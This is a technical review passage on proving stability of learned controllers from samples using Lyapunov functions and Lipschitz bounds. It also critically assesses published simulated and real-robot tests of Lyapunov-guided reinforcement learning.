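In a separate set of experiments, Long and colleagues prove the condition for small networks and known equations. They train the controller and V together, then use α,β-CROWN, a program that computes guaranteed bounds on a network's output over whole boxes of inputs. If the bounds on a box are too loose, the program splits the box and tries again. It checks the condition at every state in the chosen sublevel set, and checks that the next M states stay inside the box under study.

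The table gives the proved region of attraction as a share of that box:

| System | State variables | M = 1 | M = 2 | M = 3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Inverted pendulum | 2 | 7.4% | 13.3% | 15.6% |
| Car following a circular path | 2 | 60.6% | 65.1% | 66.5% |
| Quadrotor in a vertical plane | 6 | 3.8% | 4.0% | 4.2% |

The pendulum's region more than doubles, while the other two grow by about a tenth. Each column has its own controller, so part of the gain may come from better control.

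The larger regions give a weaker guarantee than ordinary sublevel sets. Every motion that starts inside converges to the target but, like the sampled oscillator, may leave the region on the way. For the pendulum with M = 2, the weights are 0.4 and 1.6, so V may rise almost fivefold after one step. With M = 3, the first weight is 0.3, and V may rise almost tenfold.

Proofs also take longer at larger M, because the program has to bound several future states and their weighted sum. Long and colleagues therefore fixed the weights in advance and used controllers with only eight neurons per layer. They report that proving the condition is still too demanding for existing tools when the controller comes from reinforcement learning and the weights are learned and depend on the state.

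## Can samples alone prove stability, and how many does it take?

A sample gives the velocity at only one state, so samples alone cannot prove that V falls throughout a region. Samples can prove this if the engineer also knows a Lipschitz constant L for the closed-loop system, meaning that the velocities at any two states differ by at most L times the distance between them. Each sample then limits the velocity at every nearby state, and finitely many samples can cover a region. If L is correct, the proof has no chance of error, unlike a statistical bound, and it leaves out no part of the region, unlike theorems that tolerate small violation sets.

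### From one sample to a ball of states

Let s be a sampled state with exact velocity y = f(s), and let x be any state within a distance δ of s. The Lie derivative at x is

∇V(x) · f(x) = ∇V(x) · y + ∇V(x) · (f(x) − y).

The engineer can compute the first term, because V is a known formula. In the second term, f(x) − y is unknown, but its length is at most Lδ. If M is the greatest length of the gradient of V in the region, the second term is at most MLδ. So V falls at x if

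∇V(x) · y < −MLδ.

If V falls at every state within δ of each sample, and every state in the region is within δ of a sample, then V falls throughout the region.

*Certifying Lyapunov Stability of Black-Box Nonlinear Systems via Counterexample Guided Synthesis* (Hsieh, Waga and Suenaga, 2025) requires twice this margin, which helps in proving results about irregularly placed samples. It also shows that the method can in principle verify any valid V. On a closed, bounded region that leaves out the target, the Lie derivative of a valid V has a negative maximum, so a fine enough covering always passes the test. But the number of samples needed grows like (1/δ)ⁿ for n state variables.

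The earlier example of a disc of radius 0.01 that hides a second resting point shows how the proof uses L, the Lipschitz constant, which is 101 for that system. With V = x² + y², a state at distance 0.5 from the target needs a sample within about 0.005 of it. Some sample must therefore lie within about 0.005 of the disc's centre, where the state moves outwards or barely moves inwards, so the proof correctly fails. If the engineer knew that L was at most 10, a spacing of about 0.05 would be enough at that distance. No such disc could exist then, because the velocity in it changes by 1 within a distance of 0.01, which requires L to be at least 100.

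### When the velocity comes from a transition

These proofs assume that the engineer can measure the velocity at s exactly. A transition gives only the average velocity (s′ − s)/Δt over the step. If the highest speed is M_f, then at a time τ into the step the state is at most M_f·τ away from s, and its velocity differs from f(s) by at most L·M_f·τ. Averaging this over the step gives an error of at most L·M_f·Δt/2, so the condition becomes

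∇V(x) · (s′ − s)/Δt < −M·L·(δ + M_f·Δt/2).

The time step therefore acts like extra spacing between samples, equal to half the greatest distance that the state can travel in one step.

This can be a large part of the total. Hsieh and colleagues include among their test systems the Van der Pol oscillator, a standard example with two state variables. Its L is about 4.6 and the region extends to a distance of 1.2, so the speed is at most about 5.6. A time step of 0.01 adds 0.028 to the spacing. They estimate that a spacing of about 0.026 is fine enough for the proof, so the time step alone would use up all of it. A time step of 0.001 would use up about a tenth.

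Sensor errors again rule out very short steps. If each recorded position may be off by e, the two velocity errors add up to 2√(e·L·M_f) even at the best step length. More samples reduce δ but not this error, so no number of samples can prove that V falls at states where its Lie derivative is too close to zero.

### Placing samples where the proof needs them

Even spacing wastes samples, as a system with one state variable shows. Suppose dx/dt = −x, V = ½x², and the engineer knows only that L is at most 2. A sample at s > 0 proves that V falls wherever 2|x − s| < s, which is the interval from s/2 to 3s/2. Seven samples, each at about a third of the previous distance, cover everything from 1 down to 0.001. Even spacing takes about 170 samples, because the small gaps required near 0.001 must be used everywhere.

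Hsieh and colleagues automate this placement with a loop that proposes a candidate V and checks it. In their experiments V is ½xᵀΘx, where Θ is a symmetric matrix with adjustable entries. At each sample, both V and its Lie derivative are linear in these entries, so each Lyapunov condition rules out every Θ on one side of a plane. The learner then picks the analytic centre of the remaining set, a point well inside it.

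To check the proposed V, the algorithm joins the samples into simplices, which are triangles in two dimensions and tetrahedra in three. For each simplex, the SMT solver dReal searches for a state x at which

‖∇V(x)‖·L·‖x − s‖ + ∇V(x) · y ≥ 0

for every corner s with velocity y. If there is no such state, at least one corner proves a fall at each point, so V falls throughout the simplex. If the solver finds one, the algorithm samples the velocity there. Should V rise at the new sample, the learner has to propose another V. Otherwise the sample becomes a new corner, and the simplices around it become smaller.

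The loop always stops because each refuted V removes the centre of the remaining choices, so the set shrinks steadily. If no choice fits the samples, the chosen family contains no Lyapunov function for the region. This negative result doesn't depend on L, because it uses only the exact velocities at the samples.

The loop proves less if it stops at a preset number of rounds. A theorem then shows only that the set of valid choices, if there are any, contains no ball of a certain radius. With two state variables and the experiments' limit of 40 rounds, that radius is about 0.45, in a cube with sides of length 1. Any ball that large inside the cube contains V = 0, which is never valid, so reaching the limit would have ruled nothing out. No successful run needed more than seven rounds.

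A third way to stop is that a simplex becomes smaller than a preset size while V has been neither proved nor refuted.

### How many samples it took

Hsieh and colleagues report these results for four systems with two state variables:

| System | Lipschitz bound | Samples | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Van der Pol oscillator | 4.6 | 488 | Proved |
| Steering controller for a car | 3.3 | 829 | Proved |
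| Unicycle following a path, neural controller | 62 | 9,825 | Proved |
| Inverted pendulum, neural controller | 12,752 | 78,182 | Neither proved nor refuted |

For the pendulum, the simplices reached the minimum size, about 0.00009 across, before all the checks had passed, so the samples did not prove that V was a Lyapunov function. Hsieh and colleagues then gave dReal the equations of motion, and it confirmed that V was one. They attribute the difficulty with samples to the neural controller, which reacts so abruptly that L is in the thousands.

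In all four cases, the learner's first proposal for V, based on 16 or 36 samples, was never refuted, and almost all the other samples were used for the proof. The number of samples needed for the proof rises steeply with the size of the region. For one polynomial system with two state variables, extending the region from radius 1 to radius 5 raised L from 5.5 to 113 and the number of samples from 96 to 116,843. One system with three state variables exceeded the limit of 500,000 samples even at radius 1.

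### Learning a model first

Zhou, De Sterck and colleagues (2022) used 9 million samples, compared with the later 488, in their proof for the Van der Pol oscillator in *Neural Lyapunov Control of Unknown Nonlinear Systems with Stability Guarantees*. They first train a network φ to predict the velocity from the state and action. They then train V on this model, along with a controller if the system has one, and use dReal to check that V falls faster than β on the model. If the model's error is always below β/M, V falls on the real system too.

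To bound the error at an unsampled point, they compare it with the nearest sample, at most δ away:

error ≤ K_f·δ + α + K_φ·δ.

K_f and K_φ are the Lipschitz constants of the true dynamics and the model, δ is the sample spacing, and α is the largest error at any sample. For the unicycle, K_f is 45, K_φ is 108, δ is 0.0001 and α is 0.007, so (K_f + K_φ)δ + α is 0.0223. Multiplying by M = 4.43 gives 0.099, just under the chosen β of 0.1. The model's Lipschitz term, K_φδ, makes up nearly half of this total. A grid with a spacing of 0.0001 would need about 100 million points to cover the two state variables alone, and the bound has to cover the actions as well.

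Hsieh and colleagues avoid the last two error terms by applying the measured velocities directly to V. Their smallest triangle for the Van der Pol oscillator was 0.0225 across, and covering the whole region with triangles of that size would take roughly 10,000 samples. Uneven placement therefore reduces the number of samples by a factor of about 20. Most of the saving comes from not using the model, which needed dense data to become accurate.

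Knowing the form of the equations reduces the number of samples needed even further. Hu and colleagues, who extend the work of Zhou and colleagues to models built from a known list of functions, used 300 samples for the Lorenz system, a chaotic system with three state variables, and 50 for a magnet that levitates an iron ball. With exact data, fewer would be enough, because each list has only six functions. The list provides the prior knowledge that Zhou and colleagues needed in the form of L, and a missing function would invalidate the proof.

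For velocity measurements with bounded errors, Hu and colleagues add a margin that depends on the gradient of V and the values of the listed functions. In both examples, all the functions are zero at the target, so the margin, unlike a constant one such as β, shrinks at the same rate as the fall in V near the target.

A model's error can also count as a disturbance. Wei, Krishnamurthy and Khorrami (2026), in *Learning Robust Control Lyapunov Functions through Lipschitz Neural Networks*, train V and a controller for known equations plus an unknown disturbance of size at most ε(x). They require

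∇V · f + ‖∇V · G‖·ε(x) ≤ −ω(x),

where the matrix G determines which state variables the disturbance affects and ω(x) is the required rate of fall. An engineer with a learned model could use its error bound as ε(x). To check the condition, Wei and colleagues divide the region into smaller pieces and use bounds on the second and third derivatives of the networks, which are tighter than bounds on their values alone. They tested the method on six simulated systems, including a cart and pole and a robot arm.

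### Trajectories that come back

A proof can also use positions instead of velocities. If two trajectories start a distance r apart, they are at most r·e^(Lt) apart after time t, so one recorded trajectory bounds how far away its neighbours can be. Over a short step, V falls only slightly, so the samples have to be very close together. Over a longer trajectory, V can fall further, but the neighbouring trajectories can also spread further apart.

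*Stability Analysis and Data-driven Verification via Recurrent Lyapunov Functions* (Siegelmann, Paganini and Mallada, 2026) builds a method on this idea. It calls a set *recurrent* if every trajectory that starts in it returns within a fixed time τ. Trajectories cannot leave the sublevel sets of an ordinary Lyapunov function, but the sublevel sets of a *recurrent Lyapunov function* only have to be recurrent. V may rise temporarily, as long as it drops below its starting value at some moment within τ.

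This removes the need to learn V. If a system converges exponentially at a rate λ, its distance from the target is a recurrent Lyapunov function for any lower rate α, as long as τ is long enough. Siegelmann and colleagues therefore fix V(x) = ‖x‖ and use the samples only for the proof. A trajectory that starts at x and reaches x(t) at some time t ≤ τ covers all starting states within r of x if

e^(αt)·(‖x(t)‖ + r·e^(Lt)) ≤ ‖x‖ − r.

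The left side allows for the neighbour that ends up farthest from the target, and the right side for the one that starts closest to it. This form applies when the region is a ball around the target. For other shapes, the neighbours must also be back inside the region at time t. L is a *one-sided* Lipschitz constant, which measures only how fast nearby trajectories move apart. It is never larger than the ordinary constant, and it is negative if nearby trajectories always move closer together.

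For dx/dt = −x, the one-sided Lipschitz constant L is −1. With α = 0.5 and t = 2, a trajectory that starts at distance 1 from the origin covers a ball of radius 0.46, and one that starts at distance 0.01 covers a radius of 0.0046. If the engineer has to allow for the disc with the second resting point, L rises to 99 and the best radius falls to about 0.0014 times the starting distance.

Because the balls shrink in proportion to the distance, each halving of the distance to the target takes the same number of trajectories. The number needed to cover the region between a small radius ε and an outer radius R grows only like log(R/ε), while an even covering needs about (R/ε)ⁿ. It still grows exponentially with the number of state variables. In the most favourable limit of the theorem by Siegelmann and colleagues, covering down to ε = R/100 takes at most about 6,000 trajectories for two state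 variables and 130 trillion for 12. Making ε ten times smaller raises these bounds by half. The bound also grows without limit as the required rate α approaches the true rate λ.

Siegelmann and colleagues compared their algorithm with sum-of-squares optimisation on randomly generated systems with quadratic terms. Their algorithm proved a faster rate of convergence than sum-of-squares in all six cases, for example 0.422 against 0.360. With two state variables, it took between 8 and 103 seconds, while sum-of-squares took about one second. With three, it ran faster than sum-of-squares in every case, taking 131 seconds against 633 for the most nonlinear system.

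The guarantee is weaker than convergence to the target, because the proof leaves out a ball of radius ε around the target and a trajectory may leave that ball before it returns. In one of the two-variable examples, ε is 0.01, τ is 2.2 and L is 0.58. The speed inside the ball is at most about 0.023, so the excursion formula guarantees only that the state ends up within about 0.11 of the target. The region extends only to 0.7 in each variable.

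### Close to the target

All the methods based on L have trouble near the target, where the system stands still and the Lie derivative is zero. In the example with dx/dt = −x and L = 2, a sample at s proves nothing below s/2, so any finite set of samples leaves a region around the target unproven. Hsieh and colleagues leave out a ball of radius 0.2 for the Van der Pol oscillator and 0.4 for the pendulum. The proof is complete outside such a ball, but it shows only that the state enters the smallest sublevel set containing the ball and stays there.

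A bound on the curvature of the dynamics can close the gap. Near the target, f(x) = Ax + g(x), where A is a matrix and ‖g(x)‖ ≤ ½H‖x‖² for some constant H. Take one sample at a small distance r along each coordinate axis. Dividing each velocity by r gives one column of A, with an error of at most Hr/2, so n accurate samples are enough to estimate the whole matrix. If the linear part is stable, the discussion of the mass on a spring showed how to find a quadratic V = xᵀPx that falls along it at a rate of xᵀQx. The Lie derivative for the full system is then at most

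−q‖x‖² + pH‖x‖³,

where q is the smallest eigenvalue of Q and p the largest eigenvalue of P. This is negative for 0 < ‖x‖ < q/(pH). Close to the target, the allowance for nonlinearity shrinks faster than the fall itself, whereas the Lipschitz allowance MLδ for a fixed spacing shrinks more slowly. A small enough error in A uses up only part of q.

Zhou and colleagues assume that A is known and that the quadratic function covers the ball they left out, whereas Hu and colleagues calculate whether it covers theirs. For the Lorenz system, their excluded ball has a radius of 0.1 in rescaled units, and the linear analysis covers balls of radius up to 0.83. For the levitating magnet, the excluded ball has a radius of 0.04, and the analysis covers radii up to 0.062. However, they take H to be the largest curvature at densely sampled states, and the curvature could be larger between those states.

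### Where does the Lipschitz constant come from?

The main weakness of these proofs is that the same objection applies to L. The difference in velocity between any two samples, divided by the distance between them, is at most L, so samples can give a lower bound on L but not an upper bound. An engineer whose samples all miss the disc would estimate L as 1 instead of 101 and certify as stable a system that has a second resting point.

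Adding a safety factor to the estimate doesn't remove the problem, because the right factor depends on behaviour outside the samples. Statistical methods can estimate L with a stated confidence under further assumptions, but the proof then holds only under those assumptions and with that confidence. For a robot whose velocity jumps when a foot lands, no finite L exists.

The published experiments avoid the problem by taking L from the equations. Siegelmann and colleagues do this, and so do Hsieh and colleagues, who call their systems black boxes but calculate L from the known derivatives of f. The experiments therefore show how many samples a proof takes once L is available, but not that samples alone can prove stability.

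Engineers know the controller, so they can bound its contribution to L. If the machine's velocity changes by at most L_m per unit of change in the state and action together, and the controller's output changes by at most L_c per unit of change in the state, the closed-loop constant is at most L_m·(1 + L_c). The network's weights give a bound on L_c. Wei and colleagues use networks whose Lipschitz constant is fixed before training, which could prevent the kind of abrupt controller that made the pendulum proof fail. L_m still has to come from physics, such as limits on masses, lengths and motor forces.

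A study of railway power supplies shows how a proof can fail without such a limit. Liu, Zheng and Lu (2026), in *Lipschitz-Guided Machine Learning Framework for Accelerating Transient Stability Analysis*, consider three to five substations that feed the same overhead line. After a short circuit, the phase angles of their voltages have to return to equilibrium. The researchers train V on simulated recordings, compute its Lie derivative on a mesh of states, and accept V if at every mesh point

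∇V · f < −L_V·(1 + L_f)·h.

Here h is the greatest distance from any state to the nearest mesh point, L_V is the greatest length of the gradient of V, and L_f is the Lipschitz constant of the dynamics.

The proof needs upper bounds on L_f and L_V, but the study uses lower bounds for both. It takes L_f from the linear approximation at the equilibrium, although the power flows depend on sines and cosines of the angles, so the rate at which the velocity changes varies across the region. It takes L_V from the steepest mesh point, although V may be steeper between mesh points.

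The formula can also fail when both constants are exact. For dx/dt = −2x and V = x² between −1 and 1, L_V and L_f are both 2, so the formula gives 6 as the most the Lie derivative can change per unit of distance. But the Lie derivative is −4x², which changes by 8 per unit near the ends of the interval. The correct bound also includes the highest speed times the Lipschitz constant of V's gradient.

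Liu and colleagues report that the Lie derivative stayed below the threshold, and they do not mention excluding a ball around the equilibrium. If the mesh covers the equilibrium, some mesh point lies within h of it. The Lie derivative is zero at the equilibrium, so with a true Lipschitz constant, its value at that mesh point could not be below the threshold. Passing the test at every mesh point would therefore prove that the estimated constant is too small.

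The method took 22 seconds for three substations and 39 minutes for five, where a method based on an SMT solver had found no proof after more than 13 hours. In hardware-in-the-loop tests, the angles returned to equilibrium after all six simulated faults. These tests support the estimated regions of attraction only at six starting states, and the mesh only at its own points, so the system could still fail from states in between.

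## What have tests on simulated and real machines shown?

An engineer can also judge a controller without a proof, by running the machine and seeing whether it settles. In published tests, controllers trained with a sampled Lyapunov objective usually do at least as well as those trained on reward alone. But some of these tests evaluate the Lyapunov function V instead of the machine's behaviour, most report only a few runs, and the gains can disappear when the machine changes.

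### Chang and Gao's simulations

Chang and Gao compared POLYC with PPO, soft actor-critic (SAC) and the Lyapunov actor-critic on five simulated machines:

| Machine | Reported outcome |
|---|---|
| Inverted pendulum | POLYC and the Lyapunov actor-critic reach upright without falling; SAC and PPO let the pendulum swing down first |
| Quadrotor, 12 state variables | POLYC tracks a horizontal path; the Lyapunov actor-critic learns no working controller |
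| Car following a path | All methods work on the training path; POLYC also works well on an unseen path |
| Walker and Hopper (legged robots) | All the methods tested earn high rewards; POLYC keeps a better posture and gait than SAC and PPO |

Most of the evidence is plotted trajectories, without counts of successes and failures. Chang and Gao's project page adds animations of POLYC, SAC and PPO, but none of the Lyapunov actor-critic, the most relevant baseline.

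The pendulum plots show that the controllers take different paths, but they don't necessarily differ in stability. Under SAC and PPO, the pendulum swings down before it rises to upright, so it still converges. From some starting states, the motor is too weak to bring it upright any other way. The Lyapunov actor-critic stabilised the pendulum in every sampled run, although its V looked worse than POLYC's near the target. Chang and Gao suggest that a better V may exist for that controller.

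The difference in performance is clearest on the quadrotor, where the controller sets the speeds of the four rotors directly. Policy-gradient methods typically need demonstrations to imitate on this problem. POLYC worked without them, though the only published evidence is a plot of one flight.

Chang and Gao attribute the car's success on the unseen path to POLYC's region of attraction. This explanation is doubtful because the state leaves out the path's curvature. It consists of the target speed, the actual speed, the heading error and the distance from the path. Different bends change how the errors evolve, so a V that falls on the training path may rise on the new one. The test is still useful because it shows how the car actually moves under changed conditions, though only on one new path.

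The learning curves for Walker and Hopper average five training runs with different random seeds. POLYC typically learned faster than PPO and about as fast as SAC. However, the curves measure reward for moving forward quickly, not stability. Even if all five runs had produced stable controllers, the formula for fresh samples would give an upper bound of 60% on the share of training runs that fail, at 99% confidence.

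### A second group's comparison

Gill and Constantiescu compared POLYC with their own methods, in which V also depends on the action. They used ten seeds per method. On the pendulum, their version of SAC earned the highest reward during the first 100,000 training steps and reached it soonest.

They also plotted one run of each trained pendulum controller. Their method held the pendulum closest to upright. POLYC came close but kept jittering, while SAC and the Lyapunov actor-critic held it steady but further from upright. A steady offset means that the closed-loop system has an equilibrium in the wrong place, whereas jitter means that it doesn't settle completely. Both faults reduce the reward, so reward curves don't show which one a controller has.

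Gill and Constantiescu then trained a simulated quadrotor to follow a recorded flight. POLYC and their version of PPO reached similar maximum rewards, and plain PPO's was slightly lower. In the plotted flights, plain PPO also followed the path, but with larger errors. POLYC therefore outperformed plain PPO in another group's experiment too, but only modestly.

The two quadrotor experiments are not directly comparable. Gill and Constantiescu's controllers set the total thrust and the rates of rotation, and a lower-level system controls the individual rotors. They chose this interface partly because it had performed better than controlling motor thrusts in earlier work. They tuned two extra settings of their own methods by hand, without reporting a systematic search. They had not tested the methods on physical machines.

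### Scoring V instead of the machine

The world-model study by McCutcheon and colleagues reports the size of the region of attraction as a percentage. To calculate it, they place 5,000 points on a grid around the goal and count those at which V falls according to their learned model. This table gives the averages over five training seeds:

| Training objective | Arm reaching for a goal | Inverted pendulum |
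|---|---|---|
| Task reward and Lyapunov bonus, equally weighted | 88.9% | 85.6% |
| Lyapunov bonus only | 85.6% | 76.2% |
| POLYC's objective | 76.8% | 70.8% |
| Task reward only (SAC) | 79.9% | 60.9% |

The percentages don't measure a region of attraction in the usual sense, because no one checks whether the machine reaches the goal from the grid points. The controller in the second row gets no task reward and earns its bonus where V rises, yet it scores higher than SAC on both machines. McCutcheon and colleagues describe SAC and POLYC as efficient at solving the reaching task. The second controller's higher score probably comes from fitting V to more varied data, as they intended, and doesn't necessarily mean better control.

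The grid also covers only part of the state. It varies three of the arm's 16 state variables, all of them position coordinates, and two of the pendulum's four. For the arm, it extends two units from the goal in each direction. If a unit is a metre, as is usual in this simulator, much of the grid probably lies beyond the arm's reach, where the model had no training data.

McCutcheon and colleagues also claim better sample efficiency, based on how quickly this percentage rises during training. Their curves therefore show how soon V fits its model, but a controller could become stable earlier or later. To make the comparison fair, they also modified POLYC by putting its objective into their own SAC-based framework. They write that POLYC improves on SAC, but in their figures for the reaching arm, SAC does better.

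*Lyapunov Function-guided Reinforcement Learning for Flight Control* (2025) has a similar limitation. It studies a simulated flight controller that keeps learning during flight, and characterises convergence by the change in a candidate Lyapunov function V. If the candidate is poor, V can rise while the aircraft settles, or fall while some other part of the state drifts.

Pauli and Barreau measured the state directly, counting how many of 12 starting states led to convergence, over five seeds. On their first example, a standard linear controller converged from four of the 12, while the learned controller converged from all of them in every seed. Every rival controller designed for the same problem from a known Lyapunov function did equally well, but the learned method had to find its Lyapunov function itself. Pauli and Barreau use known equations, so these results are evidence about learned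 Lyapunov functions in general, not about fitting them from sampled transitions.

Their results also show that convergence alone is an incomplete measure of a controller's performance. In one setting, the learned controller had the shortest settling time, 6.0 seconds, but its control signal peaked at 8,600. A real motor may be unable to deliver such a signal, and limiting the signal would change the closed-loop system.

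Tracking error is another independent measure. *L-Learning* (2026) reports it for a Crazyflie, a miniature quadrotor, simulated in the PyBullet physics engine. Its Lyapunov-based method followed changes in orientation with much smaller errors than PID control, the standard industrial method, and needed less data and training time than two reinforcement-learning methods. A smaller tracking error is good evidence of better control, but only for the manoeuvres tested.

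### Training against a changing machine

A simulator never matches a machine exactly, so a controller that is stable in training may be unstable in use. *Adversarially Robust Neural Lyapunov Control* (Wei, Jiang and colleagues, 2024) addresses this by training a second network, the adversary, to disturb the machine. Training alternates between the adversary and the controller with its V, which learn to meet the Lyapunov conditions despite the disturbances. When the machine's equations are unknown, the method first learns a model from transitions, and the adversary adds errors to the model's predictions.

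The tests used a pendulum, a cart and pole, a car following a circle, and a two-link pendulum. Quantities such as mass, length and friction varied during each test. One set of tests drew these changes at random from a wider range than in training, and another let the trained adversary choose them. Each machine went through both sets with known and with unknown equations, which gives 16 cases.

The adversarially trained controller reached the target in all 16 cases. The original method of Chang and colleagues, which trains without disturbances, failed in six, all on the car or the two-link pendulum. Reinforcement learning with an adversary but no Lyapunov function also failed on the two-link pendulum. Neither a Lyapunov objective nor an adversary was therefore enough on its own to make controllers robust to these changes.

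The plotted curves show the state, so they do not depend on the Lyapunov function V. But in each case every method started from the same random state, and 16 successes from 16 starts are weak evidence of success across a whole region. A second set of tests averaged ten runs for each combination of physical parameters. The adversarially trained controller did best in these tests too, except on the car with unknown equations.

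The tests with a trained adversary also give the new method an advantage. The adversary learned by attacking the new controller, which was trained against it, while the other controllers had never been exposed to it. A fairer test would train a fresh adversary against each finished controller. All these machines were simulated, so the gap in the experiments is between one simulation and another.

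Randomising the simulator alone is an important alternative. *ContractionPPO* (2026), which adds a different stability certificate to PPO, cites earlier work that used PPO with heavy randomisation to train a real robot to trot and bound, but without a formal guarantee of stability. Wei, Jiang and colleagues also tested a version of their Lyapunov method with random disturbances. It did better than training without disturbances on some machines and worse on others.

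### When the payload changes

Cirrincione and Fagiolini tested how well their shielded controller copes with different loads. The classical adaptive controller that it corrects is itself a strong baseline, designed for stable tracking. The machine is a simulated two-joint arm. This table gives the average tracking error in radians, over five evaluation seeds per condition:

| Payload (kg) | Classical, normal friction | With learned correction | Classical, five times the friction | With learned correction |
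|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.0 | 0.500 | 22.103 | 0.465 | 0.584 |
| 0.2 | 0.418 | 3.602 | 0.400 | 0.917 |
| 0.4 | 0.416 | 0.194 | 0.405 | 0.209 |
| 0.6 | 0.459 | 0.491 | 0.450 | 0.389 |
| 0.8 | 0.518 | 0.637 | 0.467 | 0.650 |
| 1.0 | 0.575 | 0.723 | 0.544 | 0.748 |
| 1.2 | 0.626 | 0.794 | 0.581 | 0.791 |
| 1.5 | 0.689 | 0.879 | 0.646 | 0.861 |

The learned correction halved the error at 0.4 kg but improved only three of the 16 conditions. (The accompanying text gives an error of 0.272 for 0.2 kg with high friction, which would be a fourth improvement.) With no payload and normal friction, the error was equivalent to three and a half full turns, even though training had included arms with no payload and both levels of friction.

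The shield, which is meant to make V fall, is partly responsible for the arm's instability. Its formula divides by ‖b‖², which measures how strongly the motors affect V, so a small violation can produce a very large torque near states where b is zero. Cirrincione and Fagiolini tried switching off the correction when ‖b‖² was very small, which reduced the instability but did not remove it.

All the results in the table come from one trained controller. Its training run stopped with a numerical error after 75 episodes, and the researchers used the best version, from episode 49. An earlier version, trained with payloads up to 0.8 kg, did better than the classical controller at 0 and 0.2 kg but worse at every payload from 0.4 kg upwards. The payloads at which the learned controller does better therefore depend on the training run.

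Another test compared the method with a classical controller that used the exact dynamics of a simulated seven-joint arm. The tracking error was 0.165 radians with the learned correction and 0.162 without it, so the correction did not improve tracking and worsened it only slightly. The error varied by less than 2% between payloads of 0 and 5 kg.

### Could the reward explain the gains?

POLYC's penalty for a rise in V acts much like an extra reward. An improvement could therefore come from giving the controller more information about the desired behaviour, rather than from the Lyapunov conditions specifically.

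In Walker and Hopper, POLYC's robots may well have stood better because POLYC also used a V that pulled the joints towards an upright posture, while PPO and SAC were rewarded for speed. Chang and Gao did not test this by comparing POLYC with PPO plus a simple penalty for poor posture. The explanation is less convincing for the pendulum, because the standard reward already penalises distance from upright, speed and torque, so PPO and SAC were also trained to stabilise it. However, Chang and Gao used standard implementations and report no special tuning.

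*Stability of Control Lyapunov Function Guided Reinforcement Learning* (2026) builds a Lyapunov function into the reward and trains with ordinary PPO. In the IsaacLab simulator, a Unitree G1 humanoid learned to track a planned walking gait, and from a standing start its state approached the gait exponentially. On a simpler system, a mass pushed along a line, the motion stayed within the bounds predicted by the theory. A suitable Lyapunov function can therefore shape behaviour through the reward alone. Showing that learning the Lyapunov function adds something would require comparing a learned function with a fixed one in the same training algorithm.

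Cirrincione and Fagiolini come closest to this comparison, but they vary V in the shield, not in the reward. At 0.4 kg with normal friction, the shield cut the tracking error by 41% with the learned V and by 5% with a V derived from the classical controller. This suggests that the learned function matters. But they swapped the functions after training, so the controller had already adapted to the learned V, and they report the comparison only at the payload where the method works best.

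They also tried seven reward formulas on the seven-joint arm, plus two changes to the arm or its nominal model, starting each run from the same partly trained networks. All nine runs ended with tracking errors between 0.178 and 0.186 radians, and the shield corrected about 70% of actions. Training from scratch reduced the error to 0.165 radians and the corrections to 36%. They conclude that V had adapted to the old controller and then restricted the new one to similar behaviour. The reward made little difference in this experiment, but all nine runs did worse than the classical controller alone, so there was no improvement to attribute to the reward.

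### A fitted V on a real robot arm

Many tests of Lyapunov-based reinforcement learning use simulators and textbook systems. *A Review On Safe Reinforcement Learning Using Lyapunov and Barrier Functions* (2025) lists tests on grid worlds, MuJoCo simulations, an inverted pendulum and the Van der Pol oscillator, as well as a drone and a quadruped. *Towards Data-Driven Model-Free Safety-Critical Control* fitted V to recordings from a physical UR5e, a commercial robot arm. The arm used its built-in velocity controller, so the experiment tested fitting on real data but not training a neural controller.

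The researchers used two of the arm's joints and defined the state by the difference between the commanded and actual velocities. From 99 noisy samples, they fitted a quadratic V that satisfied V̇ + 5V ≤ 0.0274. Using 499 new samples, they found with 99% confidence that the violation rate was at most 7.39%. Their formula adds 6.79 percentage points to the observed rate for sampling uncertainty, so three of the 499 samples violated the condition. An exact calculation from the binomial distribution would lower the bound to about 2%.

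The allowance of 0.0274 lets V settle anywhere up to 0.0274/5, or about 0.0055. With the fitted matrix, a V that small still permits a velocity error of up to 0.36 radians per second in the least favourable direction, which is large compared with the starting velocities, which ranged only from 0 to 1. The fit therefore shows that large errors shrink quickly, but not that the arm follows its commands accurately.

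The study then used the fitted decay rate, λ = 5, to keep the two joints out of forbidden regions. A filter limited the arm's speed towards a region to αh − ε, where h is the remaining distance, α is a rate chosen below λ, and ε is the allowance from the fit or a larger value. The commanded path was designed to cross the regions. The arm stayed outside them in all 20 combinations of four α values up to 4 and five ε values. When α was instead set above λ, between 10 and 50, and ε was zero, the arm entered by up to 0.0028.

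This outcome is an independent measure of safety on real hardware, but it doesn't establish that the fitted λ kept the arm safe, because the unsafe runs changed both α and ε. Under the filter's formula, the arm should stop approaching the boundary at a distance of ε/α. At α = 4, the predicted closest distances range from 0.0069 to 0.0200 across the five values of ε, and the measured distances ranged from 0.0070 to 0.0203. With ε = 0, the predicted stopping point is the boundary itself, so even the slightest tracking error takes the arm across it at any α. Running the arm with α = 4 and ε = 0 would show whether the fitted λ or the extra margin from ε kept it safe.
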